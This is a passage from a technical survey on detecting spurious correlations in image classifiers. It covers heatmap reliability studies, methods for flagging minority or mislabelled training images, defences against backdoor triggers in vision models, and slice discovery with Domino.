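Annotation errors add to the problem. In the rapeseed images, one box covers a few plants and another covers the whole field, so the same yellow flowers count as spurious in one image and core in the other. A watermark printed across the object is spurious but can count as core, because it lies inside the box. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the indices measure reliance on whatever is outside the annotated region, and that nobody has validated them against known spurious cues. Replacing the boxes with exact outlines usually changed the scores by less than 0.05.

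A partial check used 4,375 images with human-made masks of the core features, adding noise either to the core or to everything else. This test and the patch indices agreed on whether the ratio was above or below 1 for 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the model and the index. If both methods put most images below 1, much of that agreement would arise by chance.

The choice of heatmap matters even more. Kang and colleagues recalculated the scores with Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights a network's internal feature maps by how strongly the class score responds to them. The correlation between the old and new scores was 0.10 to 0.33 for M-TSI and close to zero for A-TSI, so two people who checked the same prediction with different methods could easily reach opposite conclusions. Deleting the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest also lowered confidence less than deleting those with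 the highest $\Delta_k$, though this comparison favours $\Delta_k$, which is itself calculated by deleting patches.

### A test with planted cues

Testing whether a method can find a cue requires a model that is known to use one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such models for *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They ask whether explanations of the network's predictions would alert her.

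They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then checked that the model had learned it. With $x^{+c}$ for image $x$ after the addition of cue $c$, and $j$ for the class that carried the cue in training, the *spurious score* is

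$$SC(c, j) = P\bigl(f(x^{+c}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

This score is the share of clean images assigned to other classes that the model switches to class $j$ when the cue appears. It is an instance-level test of the kind described in the previous section, averaged over many images. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every cue and class.

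The test excludes models between the two thresholds, although real classifiers may well fall there. The limits in the previous section imply a score of about 0.3 for Kumar's Waterbirds classifier, with a water background as the cue. The experiments therefore concern very strong reliance, which should be the easiest kind to detect.

Three measures of reliability compare heatmaps from the two kinds of model. The similarity score for heatmaps is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

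- The Known Spurious Signal Detection Measure (K-SSD) takes an image with the cue and compares the spurious model's heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) takes an image *without* the cue and compares the spurious model's heatmap with the normal model's. A high value is bad, because the faulty model then looks like a sound one.
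- The False Alarm Measure (FAM) makes the same comparison on an image *with* the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the sound model then looks faulty.

The heatmaps came from four methods based on the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. One method uses the gradient as it is. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. For bone age the results were:

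| Measure | Tag, first three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, first three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| CCM | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| FAM | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

When the tag was in the image, the spurious model's heatmaps highlighted it, but they largely failed on the blur. The normal model's heatmaps also highlighted the tag, and their similarity to the ideal heatmap for a model that uses the tag was between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided Backpropagation was the best method for finding the tag, but it also gave the most false alarms.

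The CCM figures are harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that heatmaps of clean images give no sign of the tag, but a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. However, any two networks may produce different heatmaps, so we would need to compare two normal models to tell whether this difference is related to the tag.

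Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept-direction method, revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they tested for those cues explicitly. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. The second kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for spurious models than for normal ones. The user still had to choose a test image with the cue.

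### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One randomly chosen group learned in advance that there might be spurious cues, and the other did not. The participants saw predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, or with none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

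| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected the spurious model. Heatmaps had some effect, since unwarned participants rated the spurious model 3 with heatmaps and 4 without, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who is neutral about a faulty model may still approve it.

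This result is less encouraging than the one with the 27 students. In the wolf study, the students saw two errors that hinted at the answer, and they were asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart. The larger study also had a control group, which makes it better evidence about what heatmaps add.

### Why clean images give no warning

A heatmap divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the image, so it can highlight the hospital tag only if the tag is present. Without the tag, the model has to classify the image by something else, such as the bones, and the heatmap will probably look reasonable. Adebayo and colleagues add that, to reveal the model's reliance on the tag, the heatmap must also explain the class that the tag goes with. A heatmap for "late puberty" may not show that the model associates the tag with "pre-puberty".

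How often a check fails for this reason depends on how common the cue is. If 2% of the X-rays carry the tag and an engineer inspects 20 at random, the chance that none of them has it is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. With 100 X-rays the chance falls to 13%, but she then has to notice the tag in one or two of the hundred heatmaps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that the position of a cue also varies between images, which makes it harder to spot. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), most work with heatmaps examines images one at a time, without a statistical test for the whole dataset. Clustering many heatmaps is one way to make a recurring cue easier to notice.

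### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain evidence of the cue, even if people miss it. They also argued that the three reliability measures are hard to interpret. In a toy example with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise had a K-SSD of 0.97, which looks like near-perfect detection.

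The Explainer Divergence Score uses a trained classifier instead of a human judge. For each planted cue (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The score is this classifier's test accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

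The hardest images are those that lack the cue and belong to a class that never had it. An ideal heatmap of such an image would show only the object, whichever model produced it, and the score in a simulation with ideal heatmaps was 0.49. With real heatmaps of these images, the score was higher, between 0.59 and 0.69 for a dataset of flat shapes and between 0.98 and 1.00 for one of three-dimensional shapes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps of the three-dimensional shapes that a person could have used.

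Learning a cue can therefore leave traces in how a network handles unrelated images. The engineer cannot yet use these traces to detect an unknown cue, because the second classifier learned from 140 models whose status was known, half of them trained on the same cue that it later had to detect. Someone who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. Training the classifier on some cues and testing it on others would be more useful. The images were also very simple, and the gap between the two datasets suggests that the result depends heavily on which images are used.

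### Heatmaps that highlight unused cues

The false alarms were a larger problem than the 2022 test indicated. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, so the watermark was uncorrelated with the class. The third version had no watermarks.

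The confounded networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones, whereas the balanced networks scored 0.89 on both. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, those for the confounded networks should assign far more importance to the watermark than those for the balanced networks.

Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, for five heatmap methods. One was layer-wise relevance propagation, with the settings that had exposed the copyright tag in the horse photographs. The ratio was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, whichever training set the network had learned from. In a comparison of the confounded and balanced networks, the training data explained only 2–3% of the variation in the ratio, while the presence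 of the watermark in the test image explained 61–70%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also picked out the watermark.

A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network learned to associate it with a class. The confounded networks' heatmaps also gave no special importance to the watermark area in images without a watermark, although its absence was evidence for "cat".

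The heatmaps may still be right about the individual prediction. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when it appeared (AUROC 0.87 on the balanced test images, 0.90 on clean ones), so it did disturb their output. But such a disturbance differs from a learned correlation and needs a different repair. The finding also may not apply to Kang and colleagues' patch removal, which measures an actual change in confidence, whereas the five methods pass signals back through the network.

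Newer methods still pass the easier test. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for sets of pixels that jointly affect a prediction, correctly highlights a decoy patch planted next to handwritten digits. Given Clark and colleagues' results, such a heatmap is convincing only when shown beside one from a second network trained on data where the patch is unrelated to the digit.

### Tracing a prediction to training images

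A model can also fail because a cue is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep images. On test images without the square, the network often misclassified sheep as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the square, because the square was not in the image.

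Bacha and George therefore look for the training images that matter most for the prediction, and then for the parts of those images that matter. For a training image $x_i$ and a test image $x_t$, they compute

$$S(x_i, x_t) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(x_i),\ \nabla_\theta L(x_t)\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_\theta L$ is its gradient with respect to the network's weights $\theta$. The gradient gives the direction in which a change of weights would increase the loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, $S$ is close to 1, and a training step that improves the prediction for $x_i$ also improves it for $x_t$. If they point in opposite directions, $S$ is close to −1 and the step does harm. The second stage calculates how much $S$ changes with each pixel of the *training* image, which gives a heatmap of that image.

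For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap lay mostly on the square. The influential images are weak evidence that the prediction relied on the square, because every sheep in the altered training set had one. The heatmap is more informative, but Clark and colleagues found that gradient methods highlight conspicuous shapes whether or not a network uses them, and a bright red square is such a shape.

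Two further experiments help answer this doubt. In the first, Bacha and George kept only the highest-ranked pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and trained the network on the result for one step. Over 1,000 pairs of training and test images, keeping the top 20% of pixels reduced the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.08. The highest-ranked pixels therefore affect what the network learns about the test image.

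In the second experiment, Bacha and George varied the strength of the cue by putting a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dogs in a small training set, then tested the networks on ships with the same patch. As more dogs carried the patch, the networks misclassified more of the ships, and a larger share of the strongest heatmap pixels in the most harmful training images fell inside the patch. That share may have risen partly because more training images had a patch to highlight. The test ships also carried the patch, so this experiment does not cover the case of the sheep, where the cue is absent at test time. The only evidence for that case is still the one illustrated example.

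The method also needs the training images, which the engineer with the finished arthritis network may not have.

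## Flagging suspect training images

An engineer who has the training images can search them for exceptions to whatever correlation the classifier has learned. In Waterbirds, these exceptions are the 240 images in the minority groups. She can list them if the images have group labels. Otherwise, she has to measure something about each image, and the available methods differ mainly in when they measure it.

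### Errors of a partly trained model

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a standard classifier, stops it early and flags every training image it gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier with more weight on the flagged images. The early classifier relies mostly on the easy cue, so it should fail on many of the minority images that a fully trained one would memorise.

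On Waterbirds, the method flagged 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the flagged images, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was among the flagged images, which gives the approximate numbers in the last two columns:

| Group | Over-representation among flagged images | Images flagged | Share of group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
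| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 times | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 times | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 times | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 times | 4 | 0.1% |

More than half of the flagged images are waterbirds on water, where the spurious correlation holds. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause. Waterbirds are 23% of the training images, so a partly trained classifier tends to predict "landbird". An early error can therefore result from a background that is unusual for the class or simply from the class being uncommon.

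When Liu and colleagues replaced each flagged image with a random one from the same group, the second classifier's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.0%. It matters little which waterbirds on land the method flags, as long as the flagged set has the right mix of groups.

The right time to stop training is hard to know. Stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, in a range of 20 to 100. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, the final worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. The validation set can be small, since 119 images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone must already suspect that the classifier relies on the background in order to label it.

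### Clusters of early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a mathematical reason to look even earlier. They analyse a two-layer network with two classes, where each image is the sum of a core part $v_c$, a spurious part $v_s$ and noise. In the first training steps the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the two parts contribute to its output roughly as follows:

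$$\text{core} \propto t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{cue} \propto t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of training images and $n_c$ the number in class $c$. Of the images with the cue, $n_{c,s}$ are in class $c$ and $n_{c',s}$ are in the other class. The squared lengths measure how strong each feature is. Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds, and a water background appears with 1,057 of them and with 184 landbirds, a difference of 873. If the theory applied exactly, water would contribute more than the bird once its squared length exceeded about 1.3 times the bird's.

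For a waterbird on land, the background pushes the output towards "landbird". The outputs for waterbirds should therefore form two clusters, a large one for those on water and a small one for those on land. A second theorem limits how much the core feature contributes to the outputs for majority images at the end of this near-linear stage. With targets of 1 or −1, the contribution is at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-strength ratios of the spurious cue and the core feature. If the cue's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the limit is about 0.14.

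The resulting method, SPARE, trains a pretrained network for one or two passes and clusters its outputs within each class. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well they separate. Later training gives more weight to images in small clusters. Unlike *Just Train Twice*, SPARE can flag an image that the network classifies correctly, if the network's output for that image differs enough from its outputs for the rest of the class.

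Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs in nine broad classes, with no group labels. They looked at the clusters after two, four, six and eight passes through the training data. Many frogs were misclassified as insects, and one of the two insect clusters consisted largely of insects on green leaves. After labelling the backgrounds by hand, they found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 82.6% for *Just Train Twice*. This comparison probably favours SPARE, because they chose which background to label by looking at SPARE's clusters.

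### When the network learns the cue slowly

Both methods depend on the network learning the cue well before the core feature. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested what happens when the gap is smaller. Their task is to sort photographs of places into four kinds, and the cue is an object that an image generator added to the scene. In the fast version, recreational scenes usually contain a golf ball. In the slow version they contain a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, so the cue is more varied and takes longer to learn. Everything else in the two versions is the same. The worst-group accuracies were:

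| Method | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balancing with true group labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow cue does less damage under standard training, and balancing with true group labels works better on it. The drops for *Just Train Twice* and SPARE therefore suggest that they flag images less accurately, not that the task is harder. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the methods placed more minority images in the majority groups when the cue was slow. By the time the network has learned the cue, it has also learned something about the scene, so it classifies some minority images correctly.

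EIIL did not get worse. It also starts from a standard model, but it searches for the division of the training images that most violates a consistency condition. *Just Train Twice* and SPARE still did far better than standard training, so early signals are weaker but still useful when the network learns the cue more slowly. In both versions, though, the network learned the cue faster than the core feature, so a cue learned at the same speed would be a harder test.

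### Fragility after training

Kumar tests a fully trained classifier, which avoids having to choose a stopping time. A fully trained network also classifies most minority training images correctly, but largely by memorising them. Kumar expects a small change to an image to be more likely to alter a memorised answer than one based on a general rule.

The test blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. The blur covers a window 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image, which removes fine detail and keeps large shapes and colours. This takes two runs of the classifier per image and needs no group labels or cut-off score. On Waterbirds the results were:

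| Group | Kind | Share flagged | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | majority | 7.3% | 256 |
| Landbirds on water | minority | 70.7% | 130 |
| Waterbirds on land | minority | 69.6% | 39 |
| Waterbirds on water | majority | 3.5% | 37 |

The test flags 462 images, of which 169 belong to a minority group. It finds 70.4% of the minority images (its recall), and 36.6% of its flags are correct (its precision). The flags for *Just Train Twice* in the earlier table correspond to a recall of about 49% and a precision of about 46% for the two minority groups together. These figures do not show which signal is better, because Liu and colleagues tuned their settings for final accuracy and used a different training run.

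Kumar then retrained the classifier so that flagged and unflagged images of each class appeared equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when balancing by the true group labels. Most of the gain was for waterbirds on land. Accuracy for landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, whereas balancing by the true group labels raised it to 89.7%.

These results come from one dataset and one training run. Kumar did not vary the amount of blur or run other methods under the same conditions. The missing comparison matters because baselines vary widely. Before any repair, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.3% for Kumar, 62.6% for Yang and colleagues, 72.6% for Liu and colleagues and 80.1% for Joshi and colleagues. Some of these researchers tuned their standard classifiers for the worst group. The highest baseline is almost the same as Kumar's result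 after rebalancing.

Memorisation may also be the wrong explanation. Blurring an image of a gull in a bamboo forest removes the details of the gull but leaves a large green area. A classifier that uses both bird and background would then rely mostly on the background, which points to the wrong class only in the minority groups. Blurring test images that the classifier gets right would help check this, since it cannot have memorised them. If predictions for minority test images changed as often as those for minority training images, memorisation would not be needed to explain the flags. The answer affects where the method can work. If blurring erased a small hospital tag, for example, the predictions most likely to change would be those for majority images, which depend on the tag.

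### Label errors and hard examples

Other methods score training images for different purposes, such as finding wrong labels or choosing a small but informative training set. Confident learning is a common method for finding label errors. It takes each image's class probabilities from a classifier that did not train on that image, and averages the probability of "landbird" over all images labelled "landbird". It then flags any image labelled "waterbird" whose landbird probability is above this average. If the average is 0.95, it will flag a correctly labelled gull in a bamboo forest with a landbird probability of 0.97. An engineer who deletes or relabels every flagged image would make the spurious correlation stronger.

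A training-dynamics map plots each image by the average probability that the network gives its label during training, and by how much that probability varies. Images with a low average and little variation are called "hard to learn". Label errors tend to fall in this group, but so can any image that the network gets wrong until late in training.

Different kinds of images can have the same loss. Suppose a partly trained classifier gives the labelled class a probability of 0.05 for a gull over the sea wrongly labelled "landbird", for the only photograph of an unusual seabird, and for a correctly labelled gull in a bamboo forest. The usual loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

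*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves something similar for a simplified network. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training images in the majority groups, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ the strengths of the cue and the core feature. If $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, then early in training every majority image has an expected loss below $\ln 2$, the loss of a coin flip, and every minority image has an expected loss above it. For Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the condition holds when the cue is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. Any score that rises with the loss then depends mainly on the cue and only weakly on how hard the bird is to recognise.

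In practice, how well such scores find minority images depends on the score and the dataset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, compared five of them. Three come from a classifier trained on the data:

- the distance between its predicted probabilities and the label (EL2N)
- its uncertainty
- the number of times it learned an image and then got it wrong again

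The other two scores measure how far an image's embedding is from a typical one. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked the training images by each score and calculated each ranking's average precision. For a random ranking, this is about equal to the share of minority images in the data.

EL2N and uncertainty did substantially better than chance on all five datasets in the main results. The forgetting count reached 23.9% on Waterbirds, where chance is 4.7%, but only 35.9% on the natural photographs of MetaShift, where chance is 30.4%. Distance from the class centre barely beat chance on a dataset of cars with misleading objects beside them (5.2%, with chance at 5.0%). Minority images stand out when a classifier has learned to expect a different cue with their label, but they apparently need not look unusual overall.

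The highest-scoring images are not always the most useful. Dharmasiri and colleagues built small training sets with the same number of images from each group. Sets of the hardest images gave worst-group accuracy equal to or lower than sets of random images. This may be because mislabelled and very atypical images also get high scores.

### Separating the three kinds of image

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, split the data in half and train a network on the first half until it classifies every image in that half correctly. They then continue training on the second half only, and record when the network starts to misclassify each image from the first half.

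The network forgets a mislabelled gull quickly, because the second half contains many similar gulls with the correct label. It forgets a rare image slowly, because few images in the second half are similar enough to change its prediction. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they gave 10% of the images a wrong label. Forgetting time separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.740 for the time the network took to learn each image. Average confidence during the first round did slightly better, at 0.947, so the second round is not always needed to find label errors. A combination of learning and forgetting times reached 0.958.

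Forgetting time can separate mislabelled images from rare ones and still confuse mislabelled images with minority images. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from planes, the images it forgot first included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, all correctly labelled. The second half presumably contained many horses on green backgrounds, which would push a plane on green towards "horse" just as correctly labelled gulls push a mislabelled gull towards "waterbird".

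Separate scores for the cue and the core feature could resolve this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trains two networks. After each pass, the first gives more weight to the images it already finds easy, so that it relies more and more on the cue. The second trains with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its own output, which leaves it to learn whatever the first cannot explain. Each image's two scores are its average losses in the two networks. If everything works as intended, the three images should look like this:

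| Image | Cue score | Core score | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea, wrongly labelled "landbird" | high | high | quickly |
| Only photograph of an unusual seabird | depends on background | high | slowly |
| Gull in a bamboo forest, correctly labelled | high | low | quickly |

The core scores of the 100 highest-scoring Waterbirds images had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the same images' scores from a network trained on the birds alone, where 1 means that the two lists are proportional. This is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because losses are never negative, and two lists of large positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated.

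Another way to separate the images is to use a small trusted dataset. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses one with group labels to weight each of the other training images. In a test with deliberately wrong class labels, almost all the mislabelled minority images received a weight near zero, while most of the correctly labelled ones received more weight than majority images. The loss cannot separate these two kinds of minority image, but the method again requires someone to know the groups. For a few hundred flagged images, it may be easier to have a person check the labels. This would show whether each label is correct, but not why the image was difficult for the classifier.

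### Planted triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants the cue by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to a small share of the training images and usually changing their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then behaves normally on new images unless they contain the trigger. The defender wants to find and remove the altered training images.

Spectral signatures, a well-known defence, takes the network's internal representation $h(x)$ of every image with a given label, subtracts the class average $\mu$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the images vary most. The score of an image is

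$$s(x) = \bigl(v \cdot (h(x) - \mu)\bigr)^2$$

and the defender removes the images with the highest scores. Although each score belongs to one image, $\mu$ and $v$ come from the whole class, so the same picture could be suspect in one dataset and ordinary in another. Nor does a high score have to mean an attack. If waterbirds vary mostly by background, the highest scores could go to the waterbirds on land.

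Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defence cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the trigger or the clean data. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the trained classifier became more likely to label anything with a hat as a cat. But cats in hats could also have been in the data by chance. Natural features can also work as triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". The spectral signatures defence assumes that altered images differ from clean ones in the network's internal representation, and an attacker who knows this can try to make the difference harder to detect.

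Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when one more such image is added to the training set. To estimate it, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. After they removed the suspect images and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks. When they used their own implementation of spectral signatures, accuracy ranged from 13% to 86%.

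The strongest-feature assumption may not hold for ordinary spurious correlations. In one of the eight attacks, 5% of the training images had the trigger, and its measured strength was close to zero because one more example made no difference. Using smaller random subsets solved the problem. A water background that appears in more than a quarter of the Waterbirds training images could be much harder to detect this way.

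### From a flag to a cue

Flags are most reliable as evidence of group membership. In Kumar's experiment, a random training image has a 5% chance of belonging to a minority group, and a flagged one has a 37% chance. But Kumar could calculate the 37% figure only because Waterbirds has group labels. An engineer without them would have 462 pictures of birds, most of them on ordinary backgrounds, and no indication that the background mattered. Yang and colleagues identified the green leaves by looking at the clusters.

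In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to extract the shared feature automatically. For each class, they collect images that the classifier assigns to that class, some correctly and some incorrectly. They then look for a small set of directions in the embeddings that is enough to produce the same prediction for both groups. If the classifier labels both landbirds on land and waterbirds on land as "landbird", these directions may represent the land. The directions are unlabeled, so someone still has to examine many images together to find out what they represent.

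## Grouping errors into subsets that share a description

An engineer with a few hundred misclassified images and no group labels can look through them for something that many of them share. Slice discovery methods automate most of that search, and many also suggest a description of each subset, such as "waterbirds in a forest".

### Coherent, and worse than the rest

Eyuboglu and colleagues give a formal definition. A slice discovery method takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, and returns functions that each decide which images belong to one slice. Let $S$ be 1 for images in the slice and 0 for all others, and let $a$ be 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The classifier underperforms on the slice by a margin $\epsilon$ if

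$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid S=1] < \mathbb{E}[a \mid S=0] - \epsilon$$

In their experiments $\epsilon$ is 10 percentage points. The slice also has to be coherent, meaning its images share a concept an expert would recognise, such as "collapsed lung, no chest drain".

Either condition, a high error rate or coherence, is easy to meet alone. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) that the set of all misclassified images has a very high error rate but adds nothing to the list of errors. The subset "birds seen from the side" is coherent, but the classifier may classify those images well. Coherence has no formula, so researchers use a measurable proxy, usually similar embeddings or a phrase that fits most of the images.

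The margin depends on what the slice is compared with. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compares it with its whole class, including the slice itself, and requires a gap of 20 points. If the slice makes up a share $s$ of the class, this gap is $1-s$ times the gap between the slice and the rest of the class. Kumar's classifier has a 36.3-point gap between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. In the balanced Waterbirds test set, half the waterbirds are on land, so the gap to the whole class is 18.2 points, just below the threshold. With the training mix, where 5% of waterbirds are on land, the gap would be 34.5 points and the slice would qualify.

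### How *Domino* finds and names slices

In the first of its three steps, *Domino* uses CLIP to turn each image into an embedding. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images and places images and text in the same space. It probably represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar models on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

The next step fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image comes from one of $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that make the data most probable, by maximising

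$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ denotes membership in cluster $j$, $z_i$ the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight on errors. At $\gamma = 0$ the method would group images by appearance alone, while a large $\gamma$ groups images with the same label and the same prediction even if they look less alike.

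Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which makes the preference strong. Suppose the prediction "landbird" has probability 0.9 in one cluster and 0.1 in another. That prediction favours the first cluster by a factor of 9 without the weight and by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, with it. The team also found that a simpler approach, which appends each image's loss to its embedding as one more number, often failed, probably because the many other numbers outweighed it.

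*Domino* fits 25 clusters and keeps those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. This measure would miss a cluster of 50 waterbirds classified as landbirds and 50 landbirds classified as waterbirds, because the two mixes would be identical. To make such clusters less likely, *Domino* starts with clusters that each contain mostly one outcome, such as waterbirds classified as landbirds.

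The last step names each slice. *Domino* averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase $t$ whose embedding $z_t$ best matches what remains:

$$\arg\max_t \; z_t \cdot (\bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}})$$

For waterbirds on land, the subtraction removes most of what waterbirds have in common, so the remainder should match "forest" better than "duck". The method can only name cues that are on its list of candidate phrases. For one collection of everyday photographs, the list consisted of "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

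### Three reasons for a bad slice

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings to test *Domino*. Each had a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and a known slice on which the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 points lower. Of these settings, 984 used everyday photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. *Domino* found 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. It also gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings.

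The settings reproduce three reasons why a classifier might fail on a slice:

- **Rarity.** The slice is a kind of image that seldom occurs in training. A classifier for hip fractures did badly on cervical fractures, for example, because the hospital's data contained few of them. There were 202 such settings.
- **Correlation.** The class goes with a cue in the training data, and the slice consists of the images where the two disagree, such as collapsed lungs without drains and normal lungs with them. There were 706 of these.
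- **Noisy labels.** Annotators made more mistakes on these images than on others, perhaps because they disagreed about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. There were 327 of these.

All three causes produce a coherent subset with many errors, so a slice that *Domino* finds may not reflect a spurious correlation. Errors in the other class can help distinguish the causes. A classifier that relies on drains should miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains and also report collapsed lungs in patients who have a drain for another reason. If it only had trouble with a rare kind of collapsed lung, there would be no reason to expect these false positives.

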